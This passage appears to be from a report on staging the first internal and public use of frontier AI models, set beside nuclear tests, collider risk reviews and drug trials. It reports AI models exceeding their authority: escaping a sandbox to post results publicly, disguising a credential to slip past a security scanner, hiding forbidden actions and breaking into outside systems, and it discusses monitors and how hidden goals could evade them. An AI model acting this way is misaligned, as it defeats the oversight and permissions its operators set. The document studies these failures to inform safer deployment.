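Early signs during training suggested that Mythos would be very capable. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before making an early version widely available to staff. The review checked whether the model might do damage when it worked with the company's internal infrastructure, a narrower question than whether outsiders could use it safely. The model passed, and staff use began on February 24, 2026.

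Six weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos to selected partners and published its system card. The card's alignment assessment drew on the usual tests, casual reports from staff, and automated monitoring of their use. Anthropic called Mythos its best-aligned model by nearly every measure it had. But early internal versions had taken a few problematic actions, and the company reported rare cases of its models doing clearly forbidden things. In even rarer cases, the models seemed to hide what they had done. Internal use of Mythos also revealed problems in Anthropic's safety processes.

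The review could still have been worthwhile, because a day is long enough to find common problems, though far too short to find rare ones. Suppose reviewers get through 3,000 realistic sessions without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the model might still fail as often as once in 1,000 sessions. At that rate, 2,000 employees running 20 sessions a day each would have about 40 serious failures on the first day, while 50 employees would have about one. Companies therefore have the same reason to stage access internally as they do externally.

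### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI built a model to work alone for very long periods, and it disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited, monitored staff use of the model revealed failures that the company's tests had missed.

In one case, staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its restricted environment should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness and got through. In another case, the model searched for other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been set. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised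 a login credential so the scanner would not recognise it.

Earlier models would have stopped at such obstacles and gone back to the user. Their clean records were little help in predicting what a more persistent model would do, so even a company with many past releases was in much the same position as one with none. OpenAI's controls had also checked actions one at a time, and a long sequence of steps can have an unacceptable outcome even when each step looks acceptable.

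OpenAI paused staff access and built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models tended to lose track of their instructions over long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. It also gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done.

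OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating was fairly generous, since it covered a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine and did no harm only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. By the formula for clean periods in the previous section, several clean weeks give only even odds of several more, unless there are other reasons for confidence. The repairs are one such reason, but replaying known failures is a weak test of whether they will prevent new ones.

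OpenAI took the episode as support for iterative deployment. The episode supports starting with a few closely watched users, but this is access staging, which a developer can do without ever having released a weaker model. The episode also shows that staff use can affect people outside the company. OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Several later record entries used the model's method, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model.

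### What staff use leaves out

The most obvious limit of staff use is the number of users. At 40,000 sessions a day, six weeks without a serious failure would be about 1.7 million clean sessions, putting the failure rate below about 1 in 560,000. A public product with 100 million sessions a day could still fail about 180 times a day. The true uncertainty is larger, because a few thousand colleagues working on related projects don't produce 1.7 million independent trials.

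Staff also have little reason to attack the system. Some may probe it out of curiosity, and the company can pay some to try harder, but few would spend months trying to get help with fraud or a weapon. In the earlier example, four groups a year tried to use the system for a mass attack. Six weeks of staff use would almost certainly include none of them, so the absence of incidents would be no evidence that the safeguards could stop such a group.

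AI company staff also use the system for unusual tasks. They write a lot of code and run a lot of experiments, but they are less likely to ask in Swahili about a child's fever or tell a chatbot late at night that nobody would miss them. A system that is excellent at coding and research could still be dangerous in those conversations.

Staff use tests a model more severely than public use in one respect, which is whether it exceeds its authority. Employees can connect a model to the company's source code and give it long tasks with little supervision, so a model that tends to exceed its authority has more valuable opportunities to do so than most customers would give it. Because these opportunities are real, the model is also less likely to treat them as a test. Staff use is therefore much better evidence about whether a model oversteps its instructions than about misuse. It is still weak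 evidence about a model with hidden goals that would wait for less supervision before acting on them.

### Staff use as a deployment decision

The harsh conditions that make staff use informative also make it dangerous, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025. Most safety policies at the time focused on testing before public release, as makers of cars and toys do. That works when the main danger is to or from the customer. But a powerful AI system can harm the public while it is still inside the company, because thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended. Testing the system after staff have used it for months is too late to prevent these harms.

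METR recommended that developers test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted them to forecast abilities before training and avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle. It pointed out that training is harder to undo than staff use or release. A company can end access quickly, but somebody may steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

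An incident in July 2026 supports METR's worry about unintended behaviour, and suggests that the danger can start even before staff use a model. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), so a policy that applied only to releases would not have covered it.

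If staff use before a first release needs its own decision, the developer has to make that decision with even less evidence than it will have for the release, and it can't require a track record at every step. The developer should therefore make the early steps small enough that a mistake is survivable. It can begin in a sealed environment, with a handful of staff and no access to anything valuable, and expand the system's permissions more slowly than it adds users.

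### OpenAI's pauses and reviews

On August 18, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence of Critical hacking ability in Astra as signs of growing risk. It had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest model it planned to release, and it was holding back its largest planned training run. eWeek reported that the company was also tightening network access and permissions across its research systems.

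A second pause followed a month later. On September 20, an agent working on a training task that involved search found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞, it took another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

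During that pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Persistence had also been the trouble with the long-running model, so what OpenAI learned in July had evidently not solved the problem.

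Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, warned that training such a model until it passes the tests it failed may leave the underlying cause in place. He asked for evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. The same caution applies to OpenAI's incident-based tests, which are valuable when new. Once the company has trained against them, it needs fresh tests to find out whether the training worked.

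By late September, OpenAI was arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model can move to the next stage, the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review.

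| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, inside sealed environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work outside those environments | The model's training, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | The model's training, filters and investigation of suspicious use |

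OpenAI isolates the model in the first stage because it does not think training alone can yet prevent harm. Staff use is much riskier because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions and replays records of earlier internal coding work. It also applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons to staff as to the public, which makes staff experience a better guide to the released product. Before a release, it reviews the alerts from staff use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

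日本時事新聞 also describes a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This helps only if somebody gives the order promptly, and in September the delay came after a person had started checking. OpenAI stops a job automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, but a person will still have to decide whether to stop a job over subtler misbehaviour.

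A company with no earlier product could adopt all of these stages except replaying internal coding work, which requires records of that work. For its first model, staff would have to write realistic tasks instead, or the company would have to keep the model in the sealed environment for longer.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

A model that passes a review for staff use need not be allowed to do every kind of work. Building its successor is probably the most consequential use, because the successor may inherit its faults. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems improving AI systems. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei also wanted companies to complete a risk assessment whenever they begin training a new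 frontier model or using it internally, which is close to what METR had asked for.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. Separately, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

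Critics mostly judged the wait by how much it would slow progress. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, which Häggström considered hopelessly inadequate from a company that could simply stop. Lifland was less critical, calling the effect "non-negligible". In the AI Futures Project's model, 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Both estimates are very uncertain.

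The wait also gives the developer time to gather evidence, but two weeks looks short for that. Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos lasted well beyond two weeks of staff use, and the company was still finding oversights late in the evaluation. The commitment covers only research aimed at improving capabilities, so staff can use the model for other work during the wait. At 40,000 sessions a day, they would complete 560,000 sessions in 14 days. If none went seriously wrong, the failure rate for that kind of work would be below about 1 in 190,000. But those sessions would not include capabilities research, so the developer would still have to start that research on a small scale and check the results before relying on them to build the next model.

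## First uses decided by calculation: nuclear tests and particle colliders

Starting on a small scale helps only if the feared harm can also happen on a small scale. Physicists have several times had to decide whether to approve a first use when the feared harm could happen only on a large scale. They had to rely on calculation because no harmless trial could have revealed whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire, or whether a particle collider could make something that consumed the Earth.

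### Trinity and the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released could heat more air, which would fuse in turn. J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to discuss this with Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's plutonium work, and they agreed that they needed more experiments (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024). Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of such a reaction was very low. But by July 1945, when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

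Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument against ignition in a secret report, LA-602, a year after the test. The wartime reasoning was probably similar. A fire goes out if it loses heat faster than its fuel supplies it, and the same is true of burning nitrogen. Fusion heats the nuclei, the nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, and the electrons give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so that energy escapes. The report defined a safety factor at each temperature:

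safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain.

Burning can spread only if the safety factor is below 1. The physicists did not know the true fusion rate, so they exaggerated it. In one version, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided, at any speed, although electrical repulsion keeps slow nuclei apart. Even so, the factor stayed above 1. It fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, which the physicists found disquieting. But a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, where the factor is far larger. According to the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, a bomb that could reach the dangerous temperatures would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres. At that size, another way of losing energy would become important and stop the reaction.

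This argument is strong because it needs only an upper limit on the fusion rate. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator partly to measure that rate, without telling the young physicists who used it what the data was for. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed.

The report still left open the possibility that burning could spread in some less simple way than the one it analysed, and it recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists at Trinity were extrapolating further from known facts.

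### Compton's "three in a million"

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton about the decision to test the bomb. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced such a figure. LA-602 contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

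Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that it was probably accurate. If so, Compton had at least set a limit, which the collider reviewers later did not. But an estimate just under the limit, with no calculation behind it, is worth very little. The limit was also quite high. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

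### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to take part in the explosion and left lithium-7 out of their model. But according to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), lithium-7 also reacted and contributed most of the explosion's energy. The paper calls this a failure of the model, because the designers understood the physics but applied it too narrowly.

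The designers of Castle Bravo were among the best physicists in the world, knew that mistakes could kill people, and had almost nine years of nuclear tests to draw on. Their mistake is a good reason to take the last doubts in LA-602 seriously. A missing reaction that multiplied the energy gain by two and a half would have overcome a safety factor of 1.6, but not the much larger factor at the temperatures that bombs produce. The Castle Bravo designers had made a best estimate, with no comparable margin for something they had left out.

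### The Moon as a collider experiment

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at very high energy. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied to letters about the collider in Scientific American and mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain a kind of quark not found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it, grow and attract another, perhaps until it had absorbed the whole planet. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that his comments brought a surge of media inquiries. The laboratory's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

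In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found that a disaster involving strange matter required four things, each of which they thought unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm, they would have to be negatively charged, and RHIC would have to be able to make them. RHIC's collisions are extremely hot and strangelets are cold, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. In one model, the chance of RHIC making a typical dangerous strangelet during its lifetime was about 2 in 10³⁵.

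Theory could not settle every property of strange matter, so the reviewers also looked for places where nature had already run the experiment. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei. Over 5 billion years, iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times with at least the energy of an earlier Brookhaven accelerator. The reviewers allowed for a strangelet made on the Moon being a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC, which leaves the equivalent of 10²² trials. The Moon is still there, so the chance of disaster per collision is probably no more than about 1 in 10²². RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so its total risk would be at most

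2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹,

or 1 in 50 billion. But iron is not gold, and the earlier accelerator was weaker than RHIC. If only closer matches count, the Moon has run far fewer trials.

| Cosmic-ray collisions that count | Equivalent trials on the Moon | Limit on RHIC's ten-year risk | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²² | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
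| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | None | 6 billion |

Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on the first row because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was heavy enough. This is reasonable, but it relies on theory, which the evidence from the Moon was supposed to make unnecessary. The limits are also fairly lenient, since the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving if the risk were exactly at the limit. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would require limits three times as high.

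*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) examines another gap in the Moon comparison. A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so anything it makes flies onward at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up in the next collision. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. The paper therefore considers the rare cases in which two cosmic rays collide head-on in space. Strangelets from these collisions would drift in interstellar gas until they became part of a new star, which they would destroy in something like a supernova.

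If p is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet, their model has such strangelets destroying about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year in a typical galaxy. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy, and would have noticed if half of them were of an entirely new kind. So

2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p < 0.0025, which gives p < 10⁻¹⁹.

With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk from RHIC would be below 2 in a billion a year, or 1 in 50 million over ten years.

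This limit would also fail if a strangelet lasted more than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, because it would decay harmlessly in space but could still be dangerous at RHIC. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined ways both limits could fail. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that observation alone gives no fully satisfactory limit, and they based their case for RHIC on the theory. They replied that the assumptions needed for the limits to fail were contrived, and that finding a gap in a limit does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

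### What counted as safe enough

Kent objected mainly to how the physicists had described their limits on the risk. The first version of the Brookhaven review claimed "a comfortable margin of error" for limits as weak as about 1 in 10,000. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But their limit of 2 in a billion a year adds up to 1 over that period, so their result was compatible with RHIC probably destroying the Earth during that time.

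Kent multiplied each limit by the 6 billion people then alive. A risk of 1 in 50 million becomes 120 expected deaths, and no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula, a physicist who helped derive the supernova limit, called this multiplication "absurd", but it is standard in risk analysis. People who consider one large disaster worse than many small ones with the same total deaths would want an even stricter limit. Kent also derived a limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which do not accept a yearly risk of killing about five people if it is above 1 in a million. Scaled up to everyone on Earth, the same standard gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.

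As Kent stressed, these figures are upper limits, and the true risk may well be zero. Kent also took seriously the objection that the calculation leaves out the benefits of research. The more lasting complaint was that nobody had discussed, before the experiment was ready, what risk would be acceptable. After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven reviewers removed their reassuring descriptions and said they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory did not seek approval again based on the revised review.

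In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another flaw. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so if physics allowed such disasters and most planets had been destroyed, the inhabitants of the surviving ones would still see much the same evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed to correct for this, and put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year. The result was reassuring, but it was not available when RHIC was approved.

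### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, prepared to start the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008, the main worry was that it would make microscopic black holes, which was possible under some theories with extra dimensions of space. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, gave several safety arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed.

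Such a black hole should decay in around 10⁻²⁷ seconds. If it did not, it would probably carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made many charged black holes over the Earth's history, and their charge would have slowed them until they stopped inside the planet. The Earth has survived, which suggests that charged black holes would not destroy it. The only exception to this argument would be a black hole that lost its charge without decaying, but the same quantum principles predict both processes.

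Giddings and Mangano nevertheless supposed that black holes were both stable and neutral. Those made by cosmic rays could then pass through the Earth, while a few from the LHC might be slow enough to stay. White dwarfs and neutron stars are much denser and would trap the fast ones. Black holes that grow quickly would have destroyed these stars, but astronomers see some that are over a billion years old, so such black holes can't exist.

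How quickly a black hole would grow depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions change gravity. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to harm the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. The two ranges overlap, so the LHC would not be dangerous, whatever the distance is. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, so if either rate is wrong, the real safety margin is probably larger.

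### When the argument itself may be wrong

Giddings and Mangano's paper gives no probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, but objects that such a number means little if the calculation behind it has a much higher chance of being wrong.

Ord and colleagues turned this objection into a formula. A disaster can happen either when the safety argument is sound or when it is flawed. The chance of each combination is the chance of that state of the argument multiplied by the chance of disaster in that state. Adding the two gives

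P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed),

where the vertical bar means "if the argument is". A safety report supplies only P(disaster | sound). Suppose this is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. Then

P(disaster) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Strigini's example of a doubtful test result used the same calculation.

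| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1,000 |

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. The supernova argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory left out heating by radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about, so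 he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Castle Bravo's designers used a bad model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and most of the disagreement is about this number. Even if a proof that the LHC is safe contained a mistake, the LHC would be dangerous only if nature allowed a harmful kind of stable black hole. Someone who puts the chance of this at 1 in a million would get the third row of the table and has little to worry about. Ord and colleagues replied that few people would claim to know the number, and that a very low value needs its own argument. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw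 would have to be below 0.15%. They wanted further work on these numbers before anyone relied on the report alone. CERN started the LHC that September.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil is safe. Nobody has suggested how dropping a pencil could end the world, they say, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. They also think a second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk, which is why they praised Giddings and Mangano's layered approach. But independence is hard to get. As Kent noted about RHIC, the limits from observation partly depended on the same physics as the theoretical arguments, so one surprise could undermine both.

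### What AI developers do not have

Physicists could make these calculations because they had theories that others had tested for decades. Konopinski and his colleagues did not know how readily nitrogen fuses, but they knew how a hot gas radiates and that a nucleus cannot fuse more often than it collides. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a system will do from how they train it. Curves fitted to smaller models can forecast its average error, but not whether it will try to get out of a restricted environment. A developer can still assume that the system will do the most harmful thing it can. That worst case is reassuring if the system is weak or has access to very little, but seldom if it is powerful and connected to the internet.

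The collider physicists could also point out that similar collisions had already happened in nature. Nobody can point to a natural precedent for an AI system more capable than any before it. Other companies' models are the nearest substitute, but they have the same problem as the table of lunar collisions. The evidence becomes scarcer as the match becomes closer, from billions of conversations with weaker models to none with the new one. Gold nuclei also behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, but a model that can recognise a test may not.

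*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) treats the lack of objective probabilities as only a difference of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers often have only imprecise expert judgement. The paper also points out that people's estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". If a developer already puts the risk at 10%, allowing for the chance that its reasoning is flawed will hardly change the estimate.

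The formula matters most when a developer claims that the risk is very low. Suppose its safety argument concludes that a release meets the limit of 1 in 50,000 used earlier. If the argument has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case is 1 in 100, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is 50 times the limit. To keep this added risk within the limit, the chance of a flaw would have to be no more than 1 in 500. A developer would need a long record of similar arguments that turned out to be right to support that figure, and it has no such record before a first release.

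## First uses made in small steps: drugs, reactors and the Space Shuttle

Unlike the physicists at Trinity and the colliders, doctors and reactor engineers can usually start small, so that a wrong calculation harms only one person or only sets off an alarm. How much protection this gives depends on what they keep small and how soon they can detect a problem.

### The TGN1412 trial

The German company TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. An antibody is a protein that attaches to a particular target, in this case CD28, a molecule on T cells, which direct much of the body's immune response. T cells normally need a second signal before they respond strongly, but TGN1412 could activate them almost by itself. In mice it mainly boosted the T cells that calm the immune system, and TeGenero expected the same in people.

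TeGenero set the first human dose in the usual way, based on the highest dose that had caused no apparent harm in animals. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the volunteers would get 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times less. After the standard correction for body size, the dose was still 160 times lower, well beyond the guidelines' recommended minimum of 10 times.

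On March 13, 2006, staff of the research company Parexel gave the drug to six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London, about ten minutes apart. Within about 90 minutes, all six were ill, and their T cells were releasing large amounts of cytokines, the chemical signals that drive inflammation. Two other volunteers got a placebo, and The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial* reported that they had no such reaction. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, all six men given the drug were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, and all survived. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) reported that all six had multiple organ failure. The doses were so close together that the last man got his before the first was seriously ill.

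A government panel led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, found no sign of contamination or a dosing error. Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reported that the drug had acted on its intended target. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that the men's reaction came from one kind of T cell, the effector memory cell, and that nobody knew in 2006 that these cells lack CD28 in the monkeys TeGenero had used. The margin of 500 was therefore measured from a monkey dose that gave almost no indication of the danger to people. *Living in LALA land?* adds that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of the other end of the antibody, which binds to different cells.

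*TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, notes that the monkeys had released small amounts of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution, and that TeGenero had done too few tests on human cells.

A short calculation would also have raised doubts, without any animals. The share of CD28 molecules that the antibody occupies is roughly

C / (C + K),

where C is its concentration in the blood and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. For a man of 70 kilograms, the dose gives a C of about 19 nanomoles per litre, and K is about 1.9. The share is 19 ÷ 20.9, or about 91%. Measured by its effect on the target, the cautious first dose was close to the maximum.

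### Lower doses and one volunteer at a time

The Duff panel made 22 recommendations. For risky new drugs, it advised researchers to consider starting at the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people, and to estimate that dose from all the available evidence, including tests on human cells. European regulators adopted this approach in 2007. If researchers had aimed for the drug to occupy 10% of the CD28 molecules, the formula would have given a dose of about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, roughly one ninetieth of the dose they used.

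The panel also wanted researchers to give the first dose to one person, then wait long enough for a reaction to develop before dosing anyone else. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that the panel called for companies and regulators to share information about bad reactions, and suggested that drugs affecting the immune system may be better tested on patients than on healthy volunteers.

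Dosing one man first would have spared the other five, but he would still have got the full dose. Starting at a lower dose could have spared all six. A Russian company later tested the same antibody in healthy volunteers, raising the dose from 0.1% to 7% of the London dose, and saw no cytokine storm.

Waiting after the first volunteer works well when a drug harms nearly everyone who takes it. If it harms one person in ten, there is a 90% chance that the first volunteer will be fine, and a 53% chance that nobody in a group of six will be harmed. Waiting also works only if researchers wait long enough. In Rennes in 2016, dozens of volunteers had taken smaller amounts of the drug BIA 10-2474 without serious harm before a group began taking 50 milligrams a day. One man went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day. Staff did not yet understand how ill he was when they gave the others their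 sixth dose the next morning. He died, and several of the others had neurological damage.

### Chicago Pile-1

In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, a stack of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Whether this chain reaction grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons in each generation per neutron in the previous one. The reaction grows by itself when k is above 1, but when k is below 1 it fades unless something supplies new neutrons. Cadmium rods in the reactor absorbed neutrons, so pulling the rods out raised k.

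The pile gave warning as it approached this point. Uranium releases a few neutrons without any help, and below k = 1 the pile multiplies them to a steady level proportional to

1 / (1 − k).

At k = 0.9 the pile multiplies the neutrons by 10, at 0.99 by 100 and at 0.999 by 1,000. If engineers plot 1 divided by the neutron count as they add material, the line falls towards zero and reaches it where the reaction becomes self-sustaining, so they can tell how close they are to that point before they reach it. Fermi's team had built 30 smaller piles to make such measurements. *The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946) says Fermi could predict days ahead, almost to the brick, when the real pile would be big enough to sustain a reaction.

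*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* says the pile worked when only partly complete, because the calculations behind the original design had put the neutron multiplication too low. An error in that direction was dangerous, but it did no harm because the team took measurements as the pile grew and knew the true figure before they had built the rest.

On December 2, the physicist George Weil pulled out the last rod in stages. At 10:37 Fermi told him to leave 13 feet of it in the pile and correctly predicted where on the graph the pen would level off. Weil pulled the rod out another foot, then six inches, and Fermi was right about the reading each time. Shortly after 11:35 an automatic rod slammed into the pile because somebody had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At 3:25 Weil pulled out one more foot. Fermi said that this time the count would keep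 climbing, and it did. He let the pile run for 28 minutes and then had an emergency rod put back. Another physicist had stood by with an axe to cut the rope holding that rod, and three men above the pile were ready to flood it with a cadmium solution.

The physics of the reaction also helped Fermi. At its peak, k was about 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled only every two minutes or so, because a little under 1% of the neutrons emerge seconds or even a minute after an atom splits. Without these late neutrons, the count would have doubled about every second. A small increase in k matters far more near 1.007, because above roughly that level the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, too fast for anyone to stop by hand. In 1961, at a small army reactor in Idaho, a crew member lifted a control rod about 20 inches when the job called for about 4. The reactor exploded in a fraction of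 a second and killed all three men there.

### Why the first Shuttle flight carried a crew

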